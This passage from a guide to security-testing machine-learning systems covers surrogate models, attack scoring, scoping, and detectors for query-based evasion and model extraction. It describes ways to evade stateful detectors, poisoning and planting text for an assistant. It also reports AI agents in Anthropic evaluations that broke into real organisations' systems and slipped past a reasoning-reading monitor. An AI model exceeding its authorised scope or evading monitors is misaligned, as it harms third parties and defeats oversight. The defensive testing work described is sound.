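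Both kinds of access remove obstacles that an outside attacker would face. A white-box attack that produces a passing photograph shows that such a photograph exists, but not that the seller could find it in 2,000 queries. The gap between the two can be large, as Li and colleagues found when they reconstructed faces.

A failed white-box attack is more useful as evidence about outsiders, because they have less information and should do no better with the same method. This holds only if the attack was well tuned. Given the results of Smith and colleagues, a single failure with the standard settings is weak evidence.

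White-box access can also help the testers choose where to use live queries. They could calculate which of 500 prohibited photographs lie closest to the decision boundary, then run the live search on the ten closest. The result would estimate the fewest queries a lucky seller might need, and the testers should report it as such because a real seller could not choose photographs this way. Extra access also creates a security risk, since anyone who steals the weights from the testers gains the same advantages. The European Commission asks developers to take this risk into account.

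### A surrogate in practice

If the client can't supply a copy, the testers may be able to build a surrogate. Microsoft's red team did this in an exercise described in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021). The target was an internal system that received requests for computing resources through a web portal. A machine learning model decided which physical server would run each requested container or virtual machine (isolated environments that let several users share one server). The team wanted to make the model overload a server.

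The exercise went as follows:

1. The red team started with valid login details, on the assumption that a real attacker could get some through phishing or from an employee who reused a password.
2. It found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the system that collected the data.
3. It used these to build its own version of the model. Hyrum Anderson, who presented the work, called it a "poor man's" replica that was probably not identical to the real one.
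4. It searched the replica offline for requests that would cause the model to put too much work on one server.
5. It logged in through a different account and requested those resources. Programs designed to use a great deal of processing power and memory could then starve the other users' containers on the same server.

The red team did not need to probe the deployed model while developing the attack. Anderson said this was important because the team did not know what logging or monitoring the model had.

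A rough surrogate is good enough if the attack leaves some margin for error. The red team only needed to know which requests would reliably overload a server, not exactly how the model would place every request. The marketplace's seller has a harder task, because the photograph must cross the decision boundary with as little visible change as possible, and a small error in the surrogate can leave it on the wrong side.

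The exercise did not test the steps the red team skipped, so it does not show whether phishing would work against Microsoft's staff or whether the defenders would have missed a long series of probes. Dark Reading also does not report how many days or queries the exercise took, so the case supports the method but does not measure how much time it saves. If the attack had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret because the replica might have been at fault. Testers need to show that other attacks developed on a replica work on the target before they treat a failed attack as evidence that the target is secure.

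### Automated testers

Scripts and AI agents save labour, but they save calendar time only if manual work is what slows the test. If a tester takes a minute to alter and upload a photograph by hand, 2,000 uploads take 33 hours. But on a single live account, the limit on blocks allows only about 40 uploads a day. The tester could do those by hand in 40 minutes, so a script would still need 50 days to finish all 2,000. On the copy, a script cuts the time from more than four working days to 200 seconds. Clients should check the limits before paying for automation.

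Automation is also better at some tasks than others. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* recommends automating as much testing as possible to find basic weaknesses, and using exploratory testing to find weaknesses that a more advanced attacker could exploit. A script that only crops and blurs photographs will not reveal that the seller can influence next month's training data. AI agents can try a wider range of ideas than such scripts, and OpenAI's GPT-Red found prompt injections that human testers had missed.

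A clean result from an automated tester is evidence only about the attacks it tried, so it doesn't show that a skilled person would also have failed. A client that wants to make that claim has to pay for some expert time. The experts can work alongside the automated tests so that the engagement doesn't take longer.

### Starting part-way through an attack

Many tests save time by giving the testers something an attacker would have to obtain. MHCLG tells teams to give testers all the login details and certificates they need to start immediately. In DORA tests, such help is called a *leg-up*. It may be information or access, such as entry to an internal network, and it lets testers who get stuck move on to the next stage. The testers describe possible leg-ups in their plan, and the European Commission requires the firm's control team, the few employees who know about the test, to provide them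 in good time.

On the marketplace, the client could put 800 planted photographs directly into the replica's training set, which saves 17 days of uploading from one account. It could also supply ten established accounts, so the testers don't have to open new ones and build up a normal history. In each case, the report has to state that the testers assumed an attacker could complete the skipped step. The testers can check the assumption about planted photographs separately by tracing harmless photographs through the real intake, as described earlier. For the accounts, a tester could try to open ten without help while the other attacks run.

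A client learns more from a leg-up that the testers request after failing at a step than from the same help on the first day. If the testers try for two weeks to phish an employee's password and fail, the client learns something about its defences before it gives them a password. Handing over the password at the start saves the two weeks, but the client learns nothing about phishing. The choice depends on whether the client already has evidence about that step, perhaps from an earlier test.

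### Combining fast and live tests

The marketplace can run a test that is both realistic and fast. The testers can run the 30 searches on the copy in 100 minutes, then upload the 30 finished photographs to the live service. Even if the classifier blocks all 30, two accounts can finish the uploads in a day. Any photograph that passes shows that the finished alteration works on the real system.

At the same time, another tester can run one complete search on ten live accounts, with all the limits and monitoring in place. This takes five days and tests whether the marketplace notices. Tests on the copy measure the success rate, and the live search shows how the defences respond to one patient seller. Because the two run in parallel, the engagement still lasts 11 days before retesting, as it would with the live search alone.

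### Scoring an attack that nobody has time to finish

Some attacks will still not fit in an engagement, such as one that needs months of access to a building or a particular employee. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, includes a method for judging such attacks. Evaluators often have design documents, and sometimes source code, which help them find a weakness faster than an outsider could. They then estimate what a real attacker would need to find and use it. This estimate, called the *attack potential*, is the sum of points for five factors. The table gives the main values from version 3.1 of the evaluation method.

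| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

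A total of up to 9 points means an attacker with *basic* potential could succeed. The next levels are *enhanced-basic* (10 to 13), *moderate* (14 to 19), *high* (20 to 24) and *beyond high* (25 or more). If a weakness needs more attack potential than the product has to withstand, the evaluators record it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass.

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples of it they need. Access for less than a day with fewer than ten samples is easy. Access for less than a month with fewer than 100 samples is moderate, and anything more is difficult.

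Suppose the marketplace's testers score the long boundary search. With one account, the seller needs three days of preparation and 50 days of uploads, which earns 7 points for time. The attack earns 3 more points because it takes a proficient attacker, and 10 for window of opportunity because it needs access for more than a month. Public knowledge and an ordinary computer add nothing, so the total is 20, and the attack requires high potential. If the seller spends $45 on nine more accounts, the same search takes eight days. Time then earns 2 points, and window of opportunity earns 4 if each account counts as a sample. The total falls to 9, and the attack requires only basic potential.

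The exercise is useful because it makes the testers write down their assumptions about the attacker. It also makes some shortened tests easier to interpret. For instance, if the testers had white-box access, they have to decide whether the seller could carry out the attack without it or would need to steal the weights. If the seller would need to steal them, the score should include the points for critical knowledge.

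For learned models, however, the score may depend more on the best published attack than on the model. The Boundary Attack took more than 100,000 queries to find a minimal change to a photograph. If the marketplace blocked half of them, one account would need almost seven years, and the score would be 32, which is beyond high. Recent attacks on commercial image services needed only 10 to 20 queries. A 20-query search takes less than a day after three days of preparation, so it scores 5. The two attacks do not aim for equally small changes, but most of the difference comes from better methods, and the score could fall this far without any change to the marketplace's classifier. A new technique can also lower a conventional product's score, but a fall from years to minutes would be unusual for a weakness that evaluators had already analysed. A report that uses attack potential for a model should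 therefore date the score and name the attack.

The method also assumes that the evaluators know which steps lead to success. With a software flaw, they can often trace the steps from a malicious request to stolen data and estimate how long each will take. Testers usually can't do this after 500 queries of a boundary search. The altered photograph may improve steadily until it passes, or it may stop improving after 600 queries. Poisoning is even harder to judge from a partial test, because a backdoor can be absent at one dose and reliable at a few times that dose.

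Finally, a Common Criteria certificate applies to a specific version of a product, but the marketplace has a new model every month, and each may be easier or harder to fool than the last. The 30 searches take only 100 minutes, so the testers could repeat them on a copy of every new model and recalculate the score.

The safest way to use attack potential for a learned model is therefore to run the attack to its full budget on a copy, count the queries, and use the points only to estimate how much effort those queries would take an outsider. If the attack never succeeds on the copy, the testers have no basis for a score. They should instead report the budget they used and the upper bound on the success rate, because a high score would imply that they knew how much more effort the attack needed.

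## What must the scope and the rules of engagement settle?

A conventional scope lists the hosts, applications and network addresses that testers may attack. For a machine learning system, even a complete list can omit the attacker's best route. The marketplace's seller, for example, can poison the model through the ordinary upload page even if every server on the list is secure.

The testers also need permission to try that route. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that the authorisation specify which of the system's behaviours testers may challenge and how, for example by planting prompts, changing documents the system retrieves, poisoning test data or triggering tools. If testers may attack a server but may not upload misleading photographs, they can't test poisoning.

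Many scopes are even narrower. Harguess and Ward note that penetration tests of AI systems often cover a single component, such as the model's *API*, the interface through which other programs send it inputs and receive its answers. The table shows what an API-only scope would leave out on the marketplace, assuming that it buys some training photographs from a supplier, stores finished models in a registry, and runs the buyers' assistant on another company's language model.

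| Point of influence | How someone could use it | In an API-only scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A seller alters a photograph until it passes | Yes |
| Listing editor | A seller gets a harmless photograph approved, then replaces it | No |
| Code that acts on the answer | A seller uploads at a busy time, if the site publishes photographs whenever the classifier is slow | No |
| Moderators' labels | A seller plants photographs, or a contractor mislabels them | No |
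| Data supplier | Someone plants photographs in the supplier's collection | No |
| Model registry | An intruder replaces the finished model | No |
| Buyers' assistant | A seller hides instructions in a listing that the assistant reads | No |

In the poisoning example, clean classifiers allowed 9 per cent of prohibited photographs with the patterned backdrop, and poisoned ones allowed 62 per cent. An API-only test of today's classifier would measure only the 9 per cent rate. More queries would not help, because the weakness is in who can contribute training data.

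### Working backwards from the harm

In *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), the testing firm Schellman advises clients to think first about the worst thing that could happen if someone exploited their system, and then to help the testers simulate it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out a more detailed workflow in six steps, which the marketplace could apply as follows:

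1. **Operational objective.** The client states what the system must achieve even under attack. "The classifier should be reliable" is too vague to test. A testable version is that no seller can keep a recognisable photograph of a prohibited item in a live listing for an hour.
2. **AI-governed behaviour.** The testers trace what the model influences. On the marketplace, this includes the classifier's answer, the decision to publish, the count of blocks against an account and the choice of photographs for the next training run.
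3. **Points of influence.** The testers list what a particular attacker can reach. An ordinary seller can upload photographs, edit listings and open accounts. Replacing a model in the registry belongs in the test only if the attacker is an insider or has already broken in.
4. **Failure criteria.** The client and the testers agree what counts as a failure before they start. For the boundary search, they might choose three or more of 30 altered photographs staying up for an hour, with at least two of three judges able to recognise the item.
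5. **Scenario.** The testers write down the attacker's access, the system's starting state, the action and the expected effect. They run the scenario once without the attack, then with it.
6. **Evidence.** The report connects the attacker's action to the system's behaviour and to the harm, and gives the number of trials and the conditions.

The fourth step is useful because a system can fail in ways that its main output doesn't show. The paper's example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. The objective is that serious alerts are never downgraded or closed without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The failure criteria include leaving relevant evidence out of the summary, since an analyst who never sees that evidence may dismiss the alert even if the assistant rated it correctly.

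The workflow also separates results that a pass-or-fail verdict would combine. An attack may work only under certain settings, or it may change the system's behaviour without causing the harm. If the classifier allows an unaltered photograph of a prohibited item, that is an ordinary error, which the team responsible for the model's accuracy should handle.

The paper illustrates the workflow with an imagined system and reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that the workflow finds more weaknesses than ordinary scoping. The workflow also depends on somebody having thought of the harm. An inventory helps testers think of more harms. Harguess and Ward recommend an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the system's data sources, training sets, model versions, data-processing steps, deployment environments and client applications. The marketplace's testers can go through the list and ask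 who could change each item and what would happen if they did. The security team might learn, for example, that a third of the training photographs come from a supplier.

Including every item in the scope may make the test too expensive. The client can leave some routes out, but the report has to name them. OWASP's advice on retrieval systems is to treat an untested ingestion path as a finding rather than assume it is safe.

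### Budgets and accounts

The query budget determines which attacker the test imitates, so the rules should set separate limits on total queries and flagged queries for each attack and each target.

A spending limit protects the client from excessive charges caused by the test. Schellman warns companies that use an outside provider's model to log and monitor its use to avoid an unexpectedly large bill. A script that sends ten queries a second at $0.001 each costs $36 an hour. If a tester leaves it running for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the bill is $2,160.

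The provider should enforce the limit on the test key if it can, because a limit in the testers' script won't stop someone who steals the key. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit.

Testing can also take up staff time. If a moderator needs ten seconds to label a photograph, 10,000 test uploads take almost 28 hours to label. The budget should cover this time, or the client should keep most test uploads out of the moderators' queue.

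The rules need to specify the number of accounts for each attack and whether testers may replace accounts that the marketplace suspends. If testers open 20 replacements without recording them, a result meant to show what one seller can do will instead show what an organised group can do. Testers may also need permission to register under invented names.

Any exemption from suspension should name the accounts, the controls it switches off and the date it ends, so that nobody mistakes the results for a test of those controls. The client should check how its fraud system links accounts. If the system links them by network address, it could suspend genuine sellers on the same network when it suspends the testers.

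### Keeping the target still

To keep the system from changing during a long campaign, the client can delay new releases until the test ends. This makes the results easier to compare but may delay security fixes. If the client can't delay releases, it should keep a dated log of every change to the model, the blocking threshold, the image processing and the moderators' instructions.

Suppose 12 of the first 15 altered photographs pass but only 3 of the next 15 do. Without the log, the testers can't tell whether the marketplace detected the attack or somebody adjusted the threshold between the two batches.

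A language model needs a longer record because its answers depend on more settings. For each trial, Allahbakhsh and colleagues record the versions of the model and its standing instructions, the retrieved documents, the tools the model may use and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. They also record the output and any actions the system took. If an outside provider runs the model, the testers should ask for a fixed version, since the provider may otherwise update it during the test.

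The testers should record the random seeds their attacks use. With the same seed, attack code and model version, another tester can usually repeat a search on the copy of the classifier. Choosing the seeds in advance also prevents testers from running many searches and reporting only the best ones. A seed may not reproduce an outside provider's answers, in which case the testers have to rely on the full transcript.

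### When to stop

Each attack already has a rule for stopping when it succeeds or uses up its budget. The rules of engagement must also specify when testers have to stop for safety. On the marketplace, the testers should stop if a real buyer orders a test item, if the site slows down, or if they reach a system outside the scope.

These rules can conflict with showing how serious a weakness is. Schellman encourages clients to let testers demonstrate the full effect of a weakness within the agreed scope, instead of stopping once they identify it. This is reasonable when the test uses an altered photograph, but recovering a thousand customers' records does much more harm than recovering five and may add little to the argument for a repair. The client and the testers should agree beforehand on how many records to recover.

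### Personal data, outside companies and other users

Attacks that recover training data can expose real people, so the rules should say who may see the results, where the testers keep them and when they delete them. Testers can check recovered records against the training data inside the client's own systems, so they don't have to take a copy away. The client's privacy staff should decide in advance whether recovering a record would count as a data breach the client must report.

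Testers can sometimes avoid exposing real customers' data. To test whether the buyers' assistant reveals addresses, for example, the marketplace can make a copy of the assistant without any real customers' data and add buyers with invented names and addresses.

The client can authorise tests only of systems it controls. It should get written permission from the provider of the assistant's model, and from the data supplier or labelling contractor if the test involves them. The model provider may mistake thousands of hostile prompts for a real attack and suspend the marketplace's account, which would cut real buyers off from the assistant. The testers should therefore use a separate account even when they have permission.

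Providers may set their own conditions. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A test can harm other users even if the attack fails. A test listing may mislead a buyer, and thousands of uploads may slow the site. The marketplace can show the listings only to test buyers and limit the upload rate. Testers should photograph replicas of items that they can't legally own.

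The buyers' assistant could repeat planted text to a real buyer, so the testers should test harmful instructions only on a separate copy of it. On the live site, they can attach a harmless phrase to an invented product name that no real buyer would search for. If the assistant repeats the phrase when asked about that product, the testers know that planted text can reach it.

The person named in the rules to remove planted data can also close the test accounts, end the exemptions and cancel the keys.

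### Automated testers

An AI agent can work for days and leave the agreed scope before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how this happened with three of its models. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills by asking them to find hidden text on an invented company's computers. The models instead gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

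The set-up had several faults:

- The test machines had an open connection to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.
- Neither company checked all the possible connections carefully enough before the tests began.
- The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could search.
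- One invented company had the same name as a real website.
- Nobody monitored the logs closely enough during the tests to notice the problem.

One model scanned about 9,000 targets, which would have taken a person about 150 hours at one a minute. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. A 34-hour run that starts at 5 p.m. on Monday ends at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, so a supervisor who works from nine to five would see only eight hours of it.

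Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it also blamed the models for misreading evidence that the internet was real and for being willing to cause harm to finish the task. These are Anthropic's own findings, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The January incident and the three from July all depended on the open connection, which a written scope would not have closed.

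Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules require several:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model being tested, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The testers first ask the model to look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.
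- They check that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't complete its task is more likely to look outside the scope.
- Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It gives the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.
- An automated monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

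A monitor can make mistakes too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews completed runs on the records of the July incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's stated reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. But in another incident, the monitor detected the problem only because the model described the harm in its reasoning. Testers should therefore use two monitors, one that reviews only the actions and one that also reviews the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours.

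The marketplace's live tests need a network connection because the testers have to reach the real upload page. Their traffic should pass through a gateway that allows connections only to the addresses in the scope. Before the test, the testers try to reach a forbidden address controlled by the client and confirm that the gateway blocks the connection. The gateway can also count queries and refuse any over the budget. These controls work even if an agent ignores its instructions or a tester makes a mistake in a script.

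An agent restricted to permitted addresses could still cause harm, for example by using the real upload page to deceive a buyer. The testers therefore need to limit what each account can do and have someone on duty who can stop the run at once. If the upload page goes offline, the agent should pause instead of looking for another way to complete its task.

### Keeping the full record

The rules should require a log of every query and answer, including the time, the account, the model version and whether the system flagged it. The client needs these records to check the success rate, repeat an attack after a repair, and investigate problems that nobody noticed during the test.

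Anthropic's investigation shows why testers may have to keep logs for months. Its July review of 141,006 runs missed a group of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic identified those records in August, and they led it to the January incident. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would probably never have found that incident. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

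Keeping full logs can conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because a logged answer may contain a recovered record. The testers can replace the record in the main log with a reference number and store the encrypted original separately, with an earlier deletion date.

### A specimen scope

This scope covers the combined live and offline tests of the classifier, the poisoning tests and the assistant tests. The live tests produce about 2,600 uploads and 1,400 blocks, slightly below the limits.

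| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harm | A seller keeps a recognisable prohibited item in a live listing for an hour, or gets a buyer's address from the assistant |
| Attacker | An outside seller with up to ten accounts and no inside access |
| In scope | Upload page, listing editor, classifier, publishing code, moderators' labels, selection of training data, buyers' assistant and its search index |
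| Out of scope | Data supplier, model registry, the model provider's own systems, phishing of staff; the report lists these as untested |
| Live tests | One boundary search, 300 simple edits, 200 photographs to compare with the copy, 30 finished photographs and 50 harmless marked photographs |
| Offline tests | 30 boundary searches on the copy, 15 training runs on the replica, 40 campaigns against a copy of the assistant |
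| Failure criteria | Three of 30 finished photographs stay up for an hour and two of three judges recognise the item; the backdrop raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points more than in clean controls; the assistant reveals one invented address |
| Query budget | Live site: 3,000 uploads and 1,500 blocks. Copy of the classifier: 75,000 queries. Assistant: 5,000 prompts |
| Spending | $250 in provider fees, with the limit set on the key; ten hours of moderators' time |
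| Accounts | Ten for the live search and five for other uploads; no replacements and no exemptions on the live site |
| Dates | 11 days before retesting, ending at least three days before the client selects the next training data |
| Versions and seeds | No new classifier during the live tests; a dated log of all other changes; seeds chosen in advance |
| Safety stops | A real person's data, a real buyer's order, a slower site or contact with a system outside the scope |
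| Personal data | Invented buyers only; if real data appears, the testers tell the client's privacy officer within an hour and delete their copy on instruction |
| Permissions | Written consent from the assistant's model provider and the hosting company before the first query |
| Other users | Only test buyers see the listings; replicas replace illegal items; no more than one upload a second |
| Automated tools | A gateway enforces the address list and query limits; a live monitor can end a run; a named person is on duty throughout every run |
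| Clean-up | The testers supply all upload numbers; the client deletes the planted data, closes the accounts and cancels the keys within two days |
| Logs | The client keeps every query and answer for 12 months, with personal data stored separately |

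## Should the assessment be a penetration test, a red-team exercise or both?

A penetration test can cover most slow attacks if the client gives the testers enough queries or a copy of the model. A covert exercise tests whether the client's staff would notice and stop a real attack. The names "penetration test" and "red-team exercise" are a poor guide to this choice because people use each one for very different kinds of work.

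### What people mean by the names

The Hack The Box course favors red teaming because it allows more time and covers more of the system. Harguess and Ward instead order assessments by depth and realism, from vulnerability assessment to penetration test to red-team exercise. They cite copying a model through many automated queries as an example of penetration testing, so testing an attack doesn't require a red team just because the attack takes many queries.

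Allahbakhsh and colleagues keep the penetration test but broaden the definition of penetration. They define an AI system as penetrated if attackers can realistically make it behave in a way that defeats its purpose, even without breaking into a server. For example, a seller who gets an altered photograph of a prohibited item into a live listing has penetrated the marketplace. Evasion and poisoning therefore belong in an ordinary penetration test.

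In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice focuses too narrowly on flaws in finished models. Red teaming began as a way of questioning plans, in Prussian war games and later in Cold War simulations. They want red teams to examine an AI system at every stage, from the first idea to its retirement, with model tests as only one part of the work. On the marketplace, such a team might have asked, before anyone built the classifier, whether sellers' uploads should go into the training data at all. They argue mainly from the history of red teaming and experience in cybersecurity, so the paper is better evidence of what narrow tests leave out than of how much a broad exercise would find.

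"AI red teaming" often means something much smaller than a red-team exercise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 competition at the DEF CON hacking conference, where thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into bad behaviour. CSET cites experts who consider this closer to stress testing than to traditional red teaming. Such a contest is short and held in the open. A client who orders "AI red teaming" to test defences against a slow attack may get a few days of hostile prompts, so the contract should describe the work required.

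### Choosing the properties separately

The two names bundle together five properties that a client can choose separately.

| Property | Usual penetration test | Usual red-team exercise | When the marketplace needs the red-team version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | To follow an attack at its real pace |
| Breadth | Named components | Any agreed route to the goal | To find ways around the classifier |
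| Secrecy | Defenders know about the test | Only a few people know | To see whether staff notice and respond |
| Goal | Find and demonstrate weaknesses | Achieve one harmful outcome | To see whether several weaknesses combine into harm |
| Access | Accounts, documents, often a copy | What an attacker could obtain | To test how an attacker would gain access |

Clients can combine features from different columns. A penetration test can last 12 weeks or include the moderators' labels, and a red team can get a copy of the classifier from the few employees who know about the exercise.

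*Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, by the security company LevelBlue, recommends that many clients start with a penetration test for coverage, repair what it finds, and then commission a red-team exercise to test impact and detection. LevelBlue sells both kinds of assessment, so it has an interest in recommending both, but the order is sensible. If cropped photographs still get past the classifier, a red team may reach its goal on the first day and teach the client little else. LevelBlue also says that the client should agree a query budget with the red team, so the team's queries are limited.

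### Does a slow attack call for a red team?

Contrary to what the course's argument assumes, a slow attack does not always need a long engagement, and a long engagement does not always have to be a red-team exercise. The 50-day boundary search takes 200 seconds on a copy of the classifier. If the search has to run on the live site, the client can give the testers more accounts or pay for a longer penetration test.

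Secrecy can make a slow attack even slower. Testers who work openly can ask the marketplace to lift its limits, but covert testers have to stay within them and may need to slow down further to avoid attention.

A red team may also have no reason to run the slow attack. If its goal is to get a prohibited item listed, it will try cropping first, as a sensible seller would. If one crop in four gets through, the team can reach its goal within an hour and has no need for a 2,000-upload boundary search. The client would learn that its filter is easy to fool, but nothing about the search it was worried about. A penetration test can include that search in its scope and run it to the full budget.

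A red team does have one advantage when an attack is slow, because it can look for a shortcut, as Microsoft's did when it built a replica from the training data it had found. This is a good reason to set a broad scope, but a client can do that for a penetration test too.

A penetration test can show whether the detection software raises an alarm, because the software will react to the same uploads in the same way whether or not the staff know about the test. Only a covert red-team exercise can show whether somebody who isn't expecting a test reads the alarm, understands it and acts.

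### How software recognises a boundary search

A boundary search submits many slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed stateful detection to catch such a series. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such a defence typically adds three parts to the classifier: a program that reduces each image to a list of features, a store of past queries, and a similarity threshold.

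*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple version:

1. The detector stores the features of an account's first k queries.
2. When another query x arrives, the detector calculates its average distance from the stored ones, D = (1/k) Σ d(h(x), h(xᵢ)), where h(x) is the list of features and d is the distance between two lists.
3. If D is below the threshold, the detector reports an attack and empties the store.

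Emptying the store after each detection gives the attacker another k queries before the next possible alarm. Keeping a separate store for each account also helps an attacker with several accounts, because each store holds only part of the search. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the original design for this reset, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with multiple accounts. The Blacklight detector instead turns small pieces of each image into short codes and compares them with codes from all users' earlier queries.

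*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks at how a whole series of queries fits together. Its detector, QPA, links each new image to the most similar earlier one. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and examines groups of more than 15 images whose totals are unusually high. A boundary search produces one large group because the attacker tries many changes around one image, then repeats this from a better image. Most ordinary uploads form small groups or none.

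They compared QPA with Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on image codes. The first four result columns below are averages over six attacks on ImageNet photographs, and the last comes from a separate test on frames from ordinary videos.

| Detector | Attack queries detected | Honest queries flagged | Queries before detection | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Video frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
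| Blacklight | 65.5% | 0.125% | 6 | 69% | 31.7% |
| PIHA | 69.8% | 0.080% | 5 | 85% | 23.7% |
| QPA | 98.5% | 0.015% | 18 | 0% | 0.2% |

In the adaptive attacks, the attacker used the detector's responses to make later queries less conspicuous. The older detectors reportedly stopped all the standard attacks, but most of the adaptive ones succeeded against them. QPA did much better, although two adaptive attacks succeeded 18 and 20 per cent of the time on a different set of images. QPA's developers ran these tests themselves, using an adaptive method that other researchers had designed to beat older detectors. A client should therefore have testers adapt their attacks to the detector it uses.

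Detectors of this kind work best against slow attacks. QPA needs about 18 queries to recognise a search, which is early in a 2,000-query attack but too late to stop many of the recent attacks that fooled commercial services with 10 to 20 queries. In QPA's own tests, some attacks succeeded within ten queries, before the detector had enough images to examine.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 uploads a day and staff need five minutes to check each alarm. At the false-alarm rates for honest ImageNet photographs, QPA would raise 15 false alarms a day, a little over an hour's work, while Blacklight would raise 125, about ten hours' work.

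Those photographs had little in common, however, and real sellers often take several pictures of the same item, so the rates for video frames may be closer to the marketplace's. At those rates, QPA would raise 230 false alarms a day and Blacklight almost 32,000. The client should run a detector on a month of ordinary uploads and count the alarms before judging it by whether it catches the testers.

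In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the classifier's scores to reduce false alarms. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift as the search proceeds. Like attack queries, stills from a fixed camera look alike, but their scores show no such trend. The detector first collects at least 15 similar images, then tests statistically whether successive scores are correlated. The marketplace has the scores, so it could use this method even though its sellers see only "allowed" or "blocked".

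On ImageNet, this detector had an average detection rate of 100 per cent and a false-positive rate of 6 per cent, and it took 45 queries on average to recognise an attack. Blacklight's average detection rate was 91 per cent and its false-positive rate was 42 per cent. When Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight to avoid false alarms, its detection rate fell to 54 per cent. These figures are better for comparing the detectors than for predicting a workload, because more than a quarter of the honest images were camera stills and the paper defines the false-positive rate in one place as a share of honest queries and in another as a share of flagged ones.

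### Detecting an attempt to copy the model

Someone copying a model wants varied queries, so a search for near-identical images will often miss the attack. The defender has to check whether the queries as a set look like ordinary use.

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector that examines the distances between one account's queries. The distances between honest queries tend to follow a bell-shaped curve, while those between artificially generated queries often don't. An attacker can hide the difference by adding dummy queries, but it takes many of them. In one experiment on a model that recognises traffic signs, avoiding detection took 41,160 dummy queries on top of 6,680 useful ones, which made the total about seven times larger. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting attacks that submit ordinary photographs from another collection, because the distances between them don't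 look artificial.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries to a language model with earlier honest ones. A separate model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the honest queries − 2 × average similarity between the two.

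The result, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero if the two sets resemble each other. The defender sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so needs no examples of attacks. The detector raised an alarm on 0.3 per cent of honest batches and on every batch entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches in which a tenth of the queries were the attacker's, and 59 per cent when the share was a twentieth.

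This approach would work poorly against the seller who copies the marketplace's classifier, even if it worked as well on photographs as on text. With ten accounts, the seller makes 2,000 of the 100,000 daily uploads, or 2 per cent. If the marketplace checks each account separately, each account's 1,000 uploads don't fill one batch of 1,500.

The low false-alarm rate may not hold on a live service, because Liu, Guo and Dong drew their honest test queries from the same collections as the reference queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied the same kind of test to real conversations with a chatbot, whose topics change from week to week. The false-alarm rate was 11.6 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent.

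Some monitoring methods also need time to learn what normal use looks like, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). If a client installs such a detector the day before an exercise, the result is unlikely to be fair.

### Linking accounts that work together

Providers first try to link accounts through shared network addresses, payment details and devices. Khilar studied what a provider could still learn from the queries if the attacker had hidden those connections. Khilar's method summarises each account's topics for a week and adjusts for what was normal in the preceding four weeks. It then searches for groups of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction.

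In the experiments, 50 accounts each sent about 33 queries per week, so none stood out by volume. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns. The group method caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. When campaigns also included ordinary questions, a variant of the method caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks. These results are more convincing than results on the development data because they come from 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the method.

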